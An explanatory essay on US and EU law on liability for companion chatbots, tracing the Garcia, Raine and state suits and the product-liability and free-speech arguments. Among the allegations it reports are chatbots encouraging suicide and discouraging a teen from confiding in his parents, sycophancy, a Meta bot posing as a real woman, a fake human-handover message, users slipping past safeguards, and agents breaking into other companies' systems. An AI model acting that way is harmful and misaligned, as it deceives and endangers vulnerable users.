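# Should AI companies be liable when companion chatbots contribute to suicide or other harm?

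## The deaths, the lawsuits and where they stand

Companion chatbots are chatbots that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Some companies, such as Character.AI and Replika, sell chatbots for that purpose. Others sell general assistants, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that some users come to treat as a friend or therapist. Since October 2024, families have been suing the makers of these chatbots over suicides, suicide attempts and delusions that the families say the chatbots caused or made worse. State governments also sued in 2026. News coverage often calls the delusions "AI psychosis", which is a popular label, not a diagnosis, for delusions or mania that appear or worsen during heavy chatbot use.

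Most of what the public knows about the conversations comes from allegations in the families' complaints. Some complaints quote chat logs at length, which provides some evidence of what was said, but the families' lawyers chose the excerpts.

The first such death to draw wide attention came before any of the American suits. In March 2023 the Belgian newspaper La Libre reported that a man in his thirties had died by suicide after six weeks of talking about climate change with a chatbot named Eliza on the app Chai. His widow told the paper that he would still be alive without those conversations. The company behind Chai then added a crisis message to the app.

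In August 2025, Reuters reported that Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old New Jersey man with cognitive impairment after a stroke, had died of injuries from a fall on his way to meet a chatbot run by Meta, the owner of Facebook. The chatbot's messages had claimed that it was a real woman and given him an address in New York. The same month, Reuters published parts of leaked Meta guidelines that had allowed the company's chatbots to hold "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and said it had removed those passages.

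### How a civil suit proceeds

A US civil suit begins with a complaint, in which the plaintiff sets out what happened and names the legal claims. Relatives of someone who has died can sue for wrongful death, but they still need a theory of why the company is liable. Most of the families in the chatbot cases use both negligence and product liability. Negligence is a failure to take the care that a reasonable company would have taken. Product liability makes sellers pay for injuries caused by defective products, and in some forms the plaintiff need not prove carelessness. The plaintiff may claim a design defect, which is a flaw in how the company planned the product rather than a fault in making one unit, or a failure to warn, which means the seller knew or should have known of a danger and did not tell users.

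The company usually responds by asking the judge to end the suit early, arguing that the law gives no remedy even if the allegations are true. This request is called a motion to dismiss, or a demurrer in California courts. Two defences suit this stage. The First Amendment protects speech, including the right to receive it, from government restriction and from many damages suits. Section 230, a federal law of 1996, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else provided.

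When judges rule on a motion to dismiss, they assume that the facts the plaintiff alleges are true. A complaint in federal court has to state a claim that is "plausible on its face", the test that the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida applied in the best known of the chatbot cases (*Order*, 2025). A family that wins at this stage can continue its case, but the judge has not found that the chatbot did what the family alleges.

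Discovery, the evidence-gathering stage, comes next. Each side can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath, so a company may have to hand over its safety tests and internal messages. At trial, the family must show that its account is more likely true than not. This includes proving legal causation, which means that the harm would not have happened without the company's conduct and that the two were closely enough connected. The parties can settle at any time. In a settlement, the company typically pays money without admitting fault, and the legal questions remain undecided.

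### Garcia v. Character Technologies

Character.AI lets people chat with characters, many of them imitations of celebrities or fictional figures, and build their own. Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, downloaded the app in April 2023, when it was still rated in app stores as suitable for children of 12 and over. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida summarised what his mother, Megan Garcia, alleges happened next. Sewell talked mostly with characters from *Game of Thrones*, in exchanges that became romantic and sexual, and also with one labelled a licensed therapist. Within a couple of months he had withdrawn to his room and quit his basketball team. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder and, not knowing about the app, blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and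 exchanged messages with his favourite character, which asked him to "come home". He died by suicide moments afterwards.

Garcia sued in October 2024. Her lawyers describe the case as the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company (Tech Justice Law, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*). She later told the Senate Judiciary Committee that chatbots had "manipulated and sexually groomed" her son (Garcia, 2025).

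Garcia's suit named Character Technologies, its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. According to Garcia, the founders had built an earlier chatbot model at Google, which refused to release it, citing its safety policies. They left and started Character Technologies. In August 2024 the company announced a $2.7 billion deal that gave Google a license to its model and took both founders back to Google.

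The defendants moved to dismiss, and in May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed Garcia to proceed with her claims for product liability, negligence, wrongful death, unjust enrichment and deceptive trade practices. The judge accepted that Character.AI is a product, at least where a claim concerns the app's design, and declined at that stage to treat its output as protected speech. She dismissed only the claim for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Florida courts typically require offensive physical contact for that claim, and the conduct must also target the plaintiff or happen in her presence, but Garcia learned of the chats only after her son's death. Google stayed in the case despite arguing that it neither made nor distributed the app. The founders could argue again, after some evidence-gathering, that the Florida court had no jurisdiction over them.

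A defendant in federal court generally has no right to appeal immediately when it loses a motion to dismiss, according to *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, a case page from FIRE, a free-speech group critical of the ruling. So the order is one trial judge's view of untested allegations, and other courts are free to disagree with it.

A court filing on January 7, 2026 showed that Garcia had agreed to settle with Character.AI, its founders and Google, so a jury will not decide her case. The same defendants settled four more suits, in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not public at the time, KEYT, a California television station, reported. Other families had accused the platform of giving children sexual content or of encouraging suicide, self-harm or violence. The judge dismissed Garcia's case and gave the parties 90 days to complete the deal or reopen the suit, according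 to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* shows that the settlement was still pending in late February and that an Orlando law firm was claiming a share of the fees.

### The end of Character.AI as a company

Character.AI changed its product before it settled. In late 2025 it stopped users under 18 from holding open-ended conversations with its characters, leaving them one-time stories and videos. It also added pop-ups that point users to mental-health resources. Lawyers call such features safeguards, a term that also covers refusals, age checks, parental controls and ending a conversation.

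One day after the settlement became public, the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) sued Character Technologies and its founders, alleging that they had marketed a dangerous product as harmless entertainment. On October 12, 2026, the company filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, which lets a business keep running while a court supervises its reorganization or sale. In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds," without specifying how much the lawsuits contributed. It also faced far larger competitors. The company reported assets of between $50 million and $100 million, according to Egypt Independent's *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a reprint of a CNN report.

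Character.ai's auction took place at the start of December. Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC won the platform for more than $32 million. Disney won certain legal claims the company holds and a non-exclusive license to some of its intellectual property for $20 million. Both sales need approval from the bankruptcy court in Delaware, which has set a hearing for December 7 and 8, and the company expects to close them around December 31. These details come from its own announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

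Much of the public argument over the sale has been about the chat logs. Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia opposed a sale of user data (Giella, *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data*). They counted more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors. The company had also tried to keep the backer of Smirks and Pangs secret until the judge made it name the investment firm Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Character.AI now promises that no accounts of users under 18 will go to the buyer, though it can hold back only the accounts it has identified as belonging to minors.

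Character.AI is selling its assets "free and clear" of claims, to the fullest extent bankruptcy law allows, according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026). A buyer on those terms generally does not take on the seller's debts. In November 2025 the lawyers behind the Garcia case said they represented several more families with claims against the company that they had not yet filed. Any such family would now be seeking compensation from the proceeds of the sale, after other creditors have made their own claims on them, or from Google.

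### Raine and the cases against OpenAI

Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide in April 2025. On August 26 his parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco Superior Court, a state court. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged Adam's suicidal thoughts, gave him information about methods and discouraged him from telling his parents. Their claims of negligence, product liability and wrongful death broadly resemble Garcia's. Much of the argument concerns safeguards that the Raines say were missing or too weak. OpenAI denies that it caused Adam's death.

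Garcia's case was against Character.AI, which sold characters to talk to, and a court could see the emotional bond as the point of the product. The Raine case concerns ChatGPT, a general assistant that Adam had first used for schoolwork, so a ruling against OpenAI would reach well beyond companion apps.

Seven more suits followed in November 2025, all concerning GPT-4o, the model that ran ChatGPT for much of 2024 and 2025. Relatives filed four of them over the deaths of Zane Shamblin, Amaurie Lacey, Joshua Enneking and Joseph Ceccanti. Allan Brooks, Hannah Madden and Jacob Irwin, who survived, filed the other three over psychological harm to themselves, including delusions. The plaintiffs' lawyers attributed the harm to the same design choices: a memory that stored intimate details, humanlike mannerisms, constant availability, prompts to keep the conversation going, and sycophancy, a model's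 tendency to agree with and flatter the user at the expense of truth or the user's interests.

The seven plaintiffs asked the California courts to put their cases and the Raines' before a single judge. They argued that the cases involved the same product, the same defendants and probably the same defences, and that separate judges might issue conflicting rulings in a field with very few appellate decisions. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, executor for Suzanne Adams, a Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself. The bank alleges that ChatGPT had fed his delusions. Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted the request on February 3, 2026, in *Order Re: Petition for Coordination* (2026). By then there were twelve cases, from Los Angeles, San Francisco, San Diego and Alameda counties. He left out a thirteenth because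 he had no sign that its lawyers had given proper notice.

The joint proceeding is called *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, Judicial Council Coordination Proceeding (JCCP) No. 5431. One judge handles the questions the suits share, but each family keeps its own claim. Coordination can also delay cases. Murphy paused all twelve until a coordination judge was in place, and barred new disputes over the pleadings or evidence in the meantime. The Raines, whose suit was the oldest, had to wait along with plaintiffs who had filed only weeks before.

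In October 2026, Tech Justice Law and its partner firms filed four more suits in San Francisco, on top of a dozen earlier ones, and expected them to join the proceeding, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). One concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon. His lawyers say that he had no history of mental illness and that ChatGPT, unprompted, drew him into philosophical conversations that convinced him he was bound to suffer. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three sessions (*Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*). If the lawyers' account is true, a prior diagnosis does not complicate this case as it does Sewell Setzer's, since a therapist had diagnosed Setzer with a disorder before his death. Two other plaintiffs, Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, say that months of use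 brought on psychosis from which they are now recovering.

### Who brings these cases

A few lawyers have handled most of the suits. The Social Media Victims Law Center, which Matthew Bergman founded in 2021 to sue social media companies, represented the plaintiffs in all five settled Character.AI cases. Tech Justice Law, an advocacy and litigation group led by Meetali Jain, worked with it on Garcia's suit and the November 2025 suits. Edelson, a Chicago plaintiffs' firm, represents the Raines.

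The law firms want damages for their clients and changes to the products. In the joint press release from Tech Justice Law (2026), the Social Media Victims Law Center says it aims to use product liability to force companies to design safer products. The Raines have asked the court to order specific safeguards, including age verification and parental controls. These firms also publish the fullest accounts of what happened to their clients. They are advocates, and some plaintiffs' firms take a share of what the client recovers, so those accounts are best read as one side's case.

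### The states

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states sued on October 14: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. The eight share outside lawyers, and their complaints contain long identical passages, but each state filed in its own courts, so judges in nine states may now rule on much the same claims.

The eight October suits rest on state consumer-protection laws, which ban unfair or deceptive business practices. The states mainly allege that OpenAI told the public its product was safe when it was not. Bernard and Hendrix, who read the complaints, report that the states cite as evidence the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings, guardrails that users can easily get around, and a pledge of computing power for safety research that OpenAI allegedly never fulfilled. Suicide is one of several alleged harms, along with violence, delusions, dangerous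 medical advice, poor tax advice and the collection of children's data. The states also cite autonomous AI agents that broke into other companies' systems, and Iowa makes OpenAI's testing of such agents a separate count.

A state enforcing its own consumer statute can usually win penalties and a court order by proving the deceptive practice, without having to prove that it caused harm, which is the hardest part of a family's case. When Garcia sued under Florida's consumer statute, she had to plead that the deception caused her actual damages. But a state's victory would not settle whether a chatbot caused anyone's death, and penalties normally go to the state.

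OpenAI answered that ChatGPT is for people aged 13 and over, that users under 18 need a parent's permission, and that its version for teenagers reduces exposure to self-harm and sexual content. It added that nearly nine in ten teenage users turn to ChatGPT for learning, information or productivity, and that teenagers average under 15 minutes a day on it, according to Levy (2026), *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*. That average has little bearing on the suits, which concern a few very heavy or very vulnerable users. The company also said it wants rules for the whole industry, "not just one company".

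Timing may help OpenAI more. According to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026), the incidents in the state complaints may all date from before August 2026, when the company introduced the teenage version. The states reply that nobody has shown the new version to be safer, and in October the watchdog group Common Sense Media said that some of the new version's protections do not work as intended. Later improvements would not excuse earlier deception, but they could weaken the argument for a court order. Both sides can also look to Meta's August settlement with nearly every state, which cut short a trial. Meta agreed to pay $18 billion and strengthen child safety on Facebook and Instagram.

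As of early December 2026, none of the suits described here had led to a reported finding that a chatbot company is liable for a death. Character.AI settled before any jury heard the evidence, and the October state suits are less than two months old. KQED reported on December 1 that the families suing in San Francisco are still "learning whether the law can hold the frontier AI developer responsible".

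## The case for liability: a chatbot as a defective product

The families' argument starts from the companies' control over their chatbots. OpenAI and Character.AI decided how the chatbots would talk, what they would remember and whether they would ever end a conversation. The companies benefit when users keep coming back. They can also change the software for everyone at once, while a parent first has to discover a problem, often from conversations that a teenager keeps private.

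American judges have long reasoned this way about physical goods. In *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling Co.* (1944), a case about an exploding bottle, Justice Roger Traynor of the California Supreme Court argued that manufacturers should pay for injuries from defective products even when nobody can prove carelessness. He wrote that a manufacturer, unlike the public, can anticipate some hazards and guard against others. It can also spread the cost of injuries across its customers. The court adopted his rule in 1963.

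The claim about profit is harder to prove. The Center for Humane Technology, an advocacy group, argues in its *Litigation Case Study* that companies build chatbots to "harvest user intimacy". OpenAI denies this, writing in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that its goal "isn't to hold people's attention". Adam Raine paid a monthly subscription, so OpenAI earned no extra fee when he talked to the chatbot for longer. His parents argue that users' attachment drove growth, and they point to a rise in OpenAI's valuation from $86 billion to $300 billion in under a year. Many other factors could explain that rise. Internal documents showing what OpenAI measured and rewarded would be much better evidence.

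### Products, services and ideas

Strict product liability requires no proof of carelessness, but it covers only products. Someone harmed by a service, such as medical treatment or tax advice, ordinarily has to prove negligence, and someone harmed by a wrong idea in a book usually gets nothing.

The standard example is *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991). Two people relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* to decide which wild mushrooms were safe to eat, fell critically ill and needed liver transplants. The US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit ruled that they could not recover damages from the publisher. The judges reasoned that product liability law covered the book as a physical object but not the ideas in it. They also found that the publisher had no duty to check the author's facts. But they distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which earlier courts had treated as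 products, by likening a chart to a compass and the guide to a book about how to use one. They added that software that fails to do what its makers designed it to do might also be a product.

A chatbot is software that produces text, so it has something in common with both the compass and the book. OpenAI's court filings describe ChatGPT as "a software-based service", according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). Earlier rulings on social media differed. In 2023, a California judge decided that Facebook was more like a service than a product. The same year, a federal judge in California considered whether each feature at issue was a product, rather than classifying whole platforms.

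Judge Conway took a similar approach in *Garcia*. She held that Character.AI is a product "so far as Plaintiff's claims arise from defects in the Character A.I. app", but not where they arise from ideas or expressions within it. The defects she cited included the lack of age checks and of tools for reporting problems. Lawyers on both sides have described her ruling loosely. Garcia's lawyers announced in Tech Justice Law's *Big Win in Our Character AI Lawsuit!* (2025) that the company's language model is a product. Arnold & Porter's *How Generative AI Cos. Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* (2026), written from the defence side, describes the question as still open. The judge did answer it, but only for claims about the app's design.

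Eric Goldman, a law professor who writes often about internet cases, thinks the distinction is "completely nonsensical". He argues in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does, which for a chatbot is producing words.

He is right about some claims and, I would not say, all of them.

The objection has little force where a family can describe the defect without quoting the chatbot, such as a missing age check or a system that never alerts a parent. It has more force when the alleged defect is sycophancy or humanlike mannerisms, which a company can tune but users meet only as words. An allegation by Zane Shamblin's parents falls in between because it concerns a false statement about how the product works. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), they say ChatGPT displayed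 a message about handing him over to a human when no such handover existed.

The distinction is hardest to apply in a suit that Scott Winters, a pastor, filed in July 2026. In Tech Justice Law's *Complaint*, Winters alleges that ChatGPT told him his symptoms were not dangerous and encouraged him to stay in a recliner. He then nearly died from blood clots in his lungs, which his doctors thought his immobility had probably caused. Trusting wrong health information from a chatbot is much like trusting the mushroom guide in *Winter*. His lawyers can answer that a book gives every reader the same text, while ChatGPT used his medical records and his faith to tailor its advice. They also allege that its reminders to see a doctor became rarer as the conversations grew longer, which is a claim about design. If a court sets aside that claim and the personalization, the rest of the suit resembles *Winter*.

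### California's two tests for a design defect

The coordinated OpenAI cases are in California's courts, where a plaintiff can prove a design defect under either of two tests from *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978). Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product fails to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect in an intended or reasonably foreseeable use. Under the risk-benefit test, a design is defective if its dangers outweigh its benefits. Jurors weigh how serious and how likely the harm was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and how it would have affected the product and its users.

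Under the risk-benefit test, once families show that the design caused the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks. This helps families a good deal because the company holds most of the evidence about its own design.

The Raines rely on both tests. They argue that ordinary consumers would not expect a chatbot to become a child's confidant and then give the child instructions for suicide, or expect its safety features to weaken during normal use. But in 1994 the California Supreme Court limited the consumer-expectations test to products whose safety jurors can judge from everyday experience. OpenAI can argue that how a language model is trained is far outside that experience. The Raines can reply that jurors do not need to understand the training to know what a chatbot should not do when a 16-year-old uses it for homework help.

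### Weighing risk against benefit in the Raine case

Much of Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, which the Raines filed in October 2025, concerns OpenAI's instructions for ChatGPT. Guidelines from 2022 required the model to refuse self-harm content. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced them with the Model Spec, a longer set of rules for the model's behaviour. Under its mental health rules, ChatGPT was to give users space to feel heard, encourage them to seek support and provide crisis resources, but it also "should not change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, the company moved self-harm from its list of disallowed content to a section about taking extra care.

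The Raines describe this as the removal of a clear safety rule in pursuit of engagement. The documents they quote support a weaker claim. The 2022 rule covered content that "promotes, encourages, or depicts" self-harm, not every discussion of suicide. Adam began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, months after the rule had gone, so his history can't be used to compare the old instructions with the new ones.

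The Raines allege that OpenAI's software scored Adam's messages for signs of self-harm and flagged 377 of them, with 181 scoring above 50% and 23 above 90%. They say flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025, and that ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16, yet no system ended a conversation or alerted his parents. Even software that acted only on scores above 90% would have had 23 chances to do so. The Raines also allege that the last image Adam uploaded scored 0% for self-harm risk. They present this as a failure of the product, but OpenAI could use it to show how unreliable automatic detection was.

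The Raines cite ChatGPT's treatment of copyright as evidence that a safer design was possible. ChatGPT refused to reproduce a protected book, so OpenAI evidently knew how to make it refuse firmly. The Raines want it to refuse questions about suicide methods, automatically end conversations on the subject, and notify parents when a child expresses suicidal thoughts.

These measures differ in how much they would affect other users. Refusing to give information about methods would barely affect most people, and OpenAI says that since early 2023 it has trained its models not to give self-harm instructions. Ending the conversation could do more harm, because it could cut off a frightened person who is talking about suicidal thoughts for the first time. Telling parents may save one child but expose another to abuse at home. The Raines do not say how often the monitoring software flags people who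 are in no danger, which a jury would need to know. ChatGPT had more than 700 million users in 2025, so if the software wrongly flagged one in a thousand, it would interrupt more than 700,000 people.

OpenAI's own later work suggests that some safeguards take little away from ordinary users. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short notes that carry warning signs from one conversation to the next. With these notes and new training, safe responses in the company's tests of long suicide and self-harm conversations improved by 50%. In everyday chats, users showed no meaningful preference between answers with and without the notes. The company did not give the starting rate, and everyday chats are a poor measure of what a distressed user loses. Still, these results make it hard to argue that better safeguards would have spoiled the product.

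A further difficulty is that nobody can trace a language model's sentence to a line of code, as engineers can with a faulty brake controller. National Law Review suggests that this may complicate the usual comparison with an alternative design. The problem is smaller for safeguards outside the model, such as software that stops a conversation after repeated flags.

### OpenAI's reply

In its answer to the suit, OpenAI said ChatGPT had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, as Bloomberg Law reported in *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The company also argued that he broke the terms of use and disguised his intentions to get around the safeguards, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*. It told PolitiFact that the Raines had quoted selectively, and it gave the court the full transcripts under seal.

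Both sides' numbers could be right, because a chatbot can recommend a crisis line 100 times and still give dangerous answers in between. What happened after each referral matters most, and the sealed transcripts should show it. The argument about misuse is weaker than it sounds, since California expects manufacturers to plan for reasonably foreseeable misuse, and a teenager ignoring the terms of use is easy to foresee. The argument may still reduce an award if jurors assign part of the fault to the user.

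OpenAI also made an admission that helps the Raines. On August 26, 2025, the day they sued, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" in long ones. It explained that ChatGPT might mention a hotline at first but much later give an answer that the safeguards should have prevented. The Raines add that GPT-4o scored 100% on a self-harm test of single questions but 73.5% when OpenAI later tested it in longer conversations. By March 2025, Adam was allegedly spending almost four hours a day on ChatGPT, so he was using it in the way that made its safeguards less reliable.

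### Failure to warn and negligence

A failure-to-warn claim does not require proof that a safer design was possible. In California, a manufacturer must warn of dangers that it knew about, or could have known about given the science at the time. The Raines say OpenAI should have told families that users could become dependent on ChatGPT and that its safeguards could fail. Their claim therefore depends partly on when OpenAI knew, or could have known, about these dangers. The company wrote in August 2025 that it had learned of the weakness in its safeguards "over time", which does not establish what it knew before Adam died in April.

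The family must also show that a warning would have made a difference. Adam's parents say they would have monitored or stopped his use. Judge Conway accepted a similar statement from Garcia as enough for her case to proceed. But a notice inside the app would have reached Adam, and his parents might never have seen it. Arnold & Porter expects such disputes to depend on how visible warnings were, when they appeared and how often.

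A negligence claim does not depend on calling ChatGPT a product, so the families could still pursue one if a court decides that ChatGPT is a service. The Raines allege that OpenAI squeezed months of safety testing into one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google event, and that Altman overruled staff who wanted more time. Internal records confirming this would be powerful evidence of carelessness, but the family would still have to link the rushed testing to the failures in Adam's conversations.

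In some states, plaintiffs who survived must also show a physical injury. In December 2025 a federal court dismissed addiction claims against the betting company DraftKings, holding that New York law requires such an injury for product liability. Someone suing there over delusions alone could lose for the same reason.

### Later fixes as evidence

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT a great deal since Adam's death. In September 2025 it introduced parental controls. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Launches Parental Controls for ChatGPT After Teen’s Death* (2025) reports that parents can set hours of use and receive alerts if ChatGPT determines that a teenager may be in distress. The Raines called the controls superficial because parents have to find them and switch them on. In January 2026 the company began estimating users' ages. TestingCatalog reported that adults whom the software mistakes for minors can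 regain full access with a selfie check, so some adults now give up some privacy for the sake of protecting minors.

ChatGPT for Teens followed in August 2026. It applies stricter rules by default to anyone the system estimates is under 18, and OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) says the chatbot should not encourage emotional dependence or imply that it has feelings. Those behaviors closely match the traits that the families call defects. The protections still depend on software guessing a user's age correctly, as TechRepublic's *ChatGPT for Teens Adds New Safeguards* (2026) notes.

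Whether jurors may treat such changes as proof of an earlier defect depends on the court and the claim. California's Evidence Code bars the use of later repairs to prove negligence, so that fear of lawsuits does not discourage companies from making them. In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), however, the California Supreme Court held that this bar does not apply to strict liability. It reasoned that a mass producer was unlikely to leave a dangerous design on the market and risk more lawsuits just to keep evidence from one plaintiff. The Raines can therefore try to use the new safeguards to support their strict-liability claims, but not to prove negligence. The federal rule also bars the use of later fixes to prove a defect, but allows them for other purposes, such as showing that a safer design was feasible when the company disputes it.

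Even in California, a later fix does not always show that a company could have made it sooner. Parental controls required no new science, so their arrival in 2025 suggests that OpenAI could have built them earlier. But a safer model in 2026 may depend on methods that did not exist when Adam was using GPT-4o.

### Duties set by lawmakers and regulators

Legislators can settle some of these questions in advance. California's SB 243, in force since January 1, 2026, requires operators of companion chatbots to maintain a protocol for preventing content about suicide, including referrals to crisis services. When an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is AI and remind the user at least every three hours to take a break. People injured by a violation can sue for actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. They still have to show that the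 violation injured them, but they no longer need to persuade a court that the duty exists. The law covers systems that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over many conversations. This definition seems broad enough to include ChatGPT, although OpenAI could contest that.

A related measure, AB 316, stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation and foreseeability, so the measure's practical effect may be modest. None of the main defences in the Raine case depends on blaming ChatGPT as an independent actor.

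The AI LEAD Act, introduced in the Senate in September 2025, would classify AI systems as products and allow claims for defective design and failure to warn. It would largely end the argument over *Winter* for the systems it covers. In February 2026, the law firm Arnold & Porter considered its passage uncertain. The GUARD Act, as introduced in October 2025, would go further by banning AI companions for minors and requiring age verification.

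Regulators have used powers that do not require them to prove that a chatbot harmed anyone. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Character Technologies and Meta, to explain how they test companion chatbots for harm to children and how they make money from engagement. The FTC issued the orders for a study and did not accuse any company of breaking the law, but the answers could cover much of what families seek in discovery. In 2025 Italy's data-protection authority fined Luka, the maker of Replika, €5 million under privacy law after finding that it had lacked a valid legal basis for processing users' data and had no effective age checks.

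The European Union has gone furthest on product liability. Its Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, and applies to products that companies place on the market after December 9, 2026. It allows compensation for death, physical injury and medically recognized psychological harm. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume a defect or a causal link if the claimant shows that it is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Those presumptions would help families with the parts of a case that are hardest in the United States. But the directive's preamble states that information is not a product, so European judges will have to decide, much as Judge Conway did, whether a family is complaining about the software or about the content of its messages.

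## The case against liability: free speech and Section 230

In the United States, a company sued over a chatbot's words can argue that the Constitution protects those words, regardless of how product law treats the app. Character Technologies made this its main argument against Megan Garcia. In its January 2025 motion to dismiss, the company argued that the First Amendment bars damages for harmful speech unless the speech falls into an unprotected category, such as incitement or obscenity. Calvert (2025) wrote that "a mountain of case-law precedent" supports this in *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct?*, an article for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a free-market think tank.

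A private lawsuit over speech raises a constitutional question because a court, which is part of the government, enforces the award. The Supreme Court held in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) that damages can suppress speech as effectively as a criminal law. A publisher that fears a ruinous verdict may withhold speech the Constitution protects.

The company relied mainly on its users' right to receive speech. It argued that a win for Garcia would change how its characters talk to everyone and chill the whole young industry. As Calvert notes, this argument lets a court avoid asking whether the chatbot or its makers are speaking. Law professor Eric Goldman sees another advantage, since a company that does not call itself the publisher can still deny being one in a defamation case. But he thinks the defendants gave up some of their best arguments by not asserting their own right to publish.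 He also admits on his blog that he is "extremely uncomfortable" celebrating a right to receive when the listener was allegedly addicted and used what he received for self-harm.

### Songs, films and games

One precedent against liability is *McCollum v. CBS* (1988). John McCollum, a 19-year-old Californian, died by suicide in 1984 after listening to Ozzy Osbourne's records, and his parents sued Osbourne and his record company. A California appeals court ruled against them, holding that the First Amendment protected the songs because they were neither aimed at causing a listener's imminent suicide nor likely to cause it. The court also found that the defendants owed no duty of care because the death was too hard to foresee.

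In *James v. Meow Media* (2002), the parents of three students killed by a 14-year-old at a Kentucky high school sued the makers of video games, a film and websites, which they blamed for the shooting. The US Court of Appeals for the Sixth Circuit held that the makers could not reasonably have foreseen the boy's reaction, and that the ideas in their works were not products. It added that liability would raise serious First Amendment problems.

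In a brief supporting Character Technologies, the free-speech group FIRE (2025) cites similar rulings on television and music. In *Davidson v. Time Warner* (1997), a federal judge in Texas feared that a duty to police recordings would leave "only the most bland, least controversial music" on sale.

The exceptions are narrow. Under *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), incitement loses protection only if the speaker intends to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to succeed. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let families sue the publisher of a manual for contract killers after a reader murdered three people. The publisher had conceded, for purposes of its motion, that it intended to help criminals. No family is likely to prove that OpenAI or Character Technologies wanted a user to die, so neither exception fits these cases well.

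Another California precedent is more useful to the families. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), the state's Supreme Court upheld a verdict against a radio station whose contest had teenagers racing to find a disc jockey. Two of them forced another driver off the road and killed him. The court held that the First Amendment did not excuse the station from liability for the foreseeable results of its broadcast. The judges in *McCollum* distinguished *Weirum* partly because Osbourne had recorded his songs years earlier and was not interacting with particular listeners. A chatbot does interact with a particular user, and it can respond when he says he is suicidal. The Raines can therefore use *McCollum*'s reasoning against OpenAI, even though the parents in that case lost.

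### Judge Conway's ruling on speech

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway accepted half of the company's argument in *Garcia*, holding that it could assert its users' rights. She compared it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young men who could not buy its beer. But the defendants also had to show that the chatbot's output was speech, and she was "not prepared" to hold that it was "at this stage".

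Her main reason was that the defendants compared the chatbots to video game characters and to people on social media without explaining the analogies. Judge Conway replied that she needed to know how a chatbot resembles these things, not just whether it does. The Supreme Court protected video games because they communicate ideas through characters, dialogue and plot. A large language model, or LLM, is the software that composes a chatbot's replies. Conway wrote that the defendants "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM are speech".

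Judge Conway also drew on Justice Amy Coney Barrett's concurring opinion in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024). NetChoice, a trade group for internet companies, had challenged state laws that limited how social media sites moderate posts. The majority reasoned that a site expresses itself when it chooses which posts to include in a feed. Barrett asked whether that would still be true if the owners told an AI tool to remove "hateful" posts and let it decide what was hateful. Conway thought Character.AI's output looked more like that AI tool's decisions than like software carrying out a person's choice.

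Garcia's lawyers at Tech Justice Law claimed more than the judge decided. They announced that Character.AI's outputs "are not protected speech" because they lack human intention. The judge agreed with the defendants that the intent requirement Garcia proposed comes from the test for expressive conduct, such as burning a flag. She then reasoned that ordinary speech must be expressive too, and left open whether Character.AI's output is expressive.

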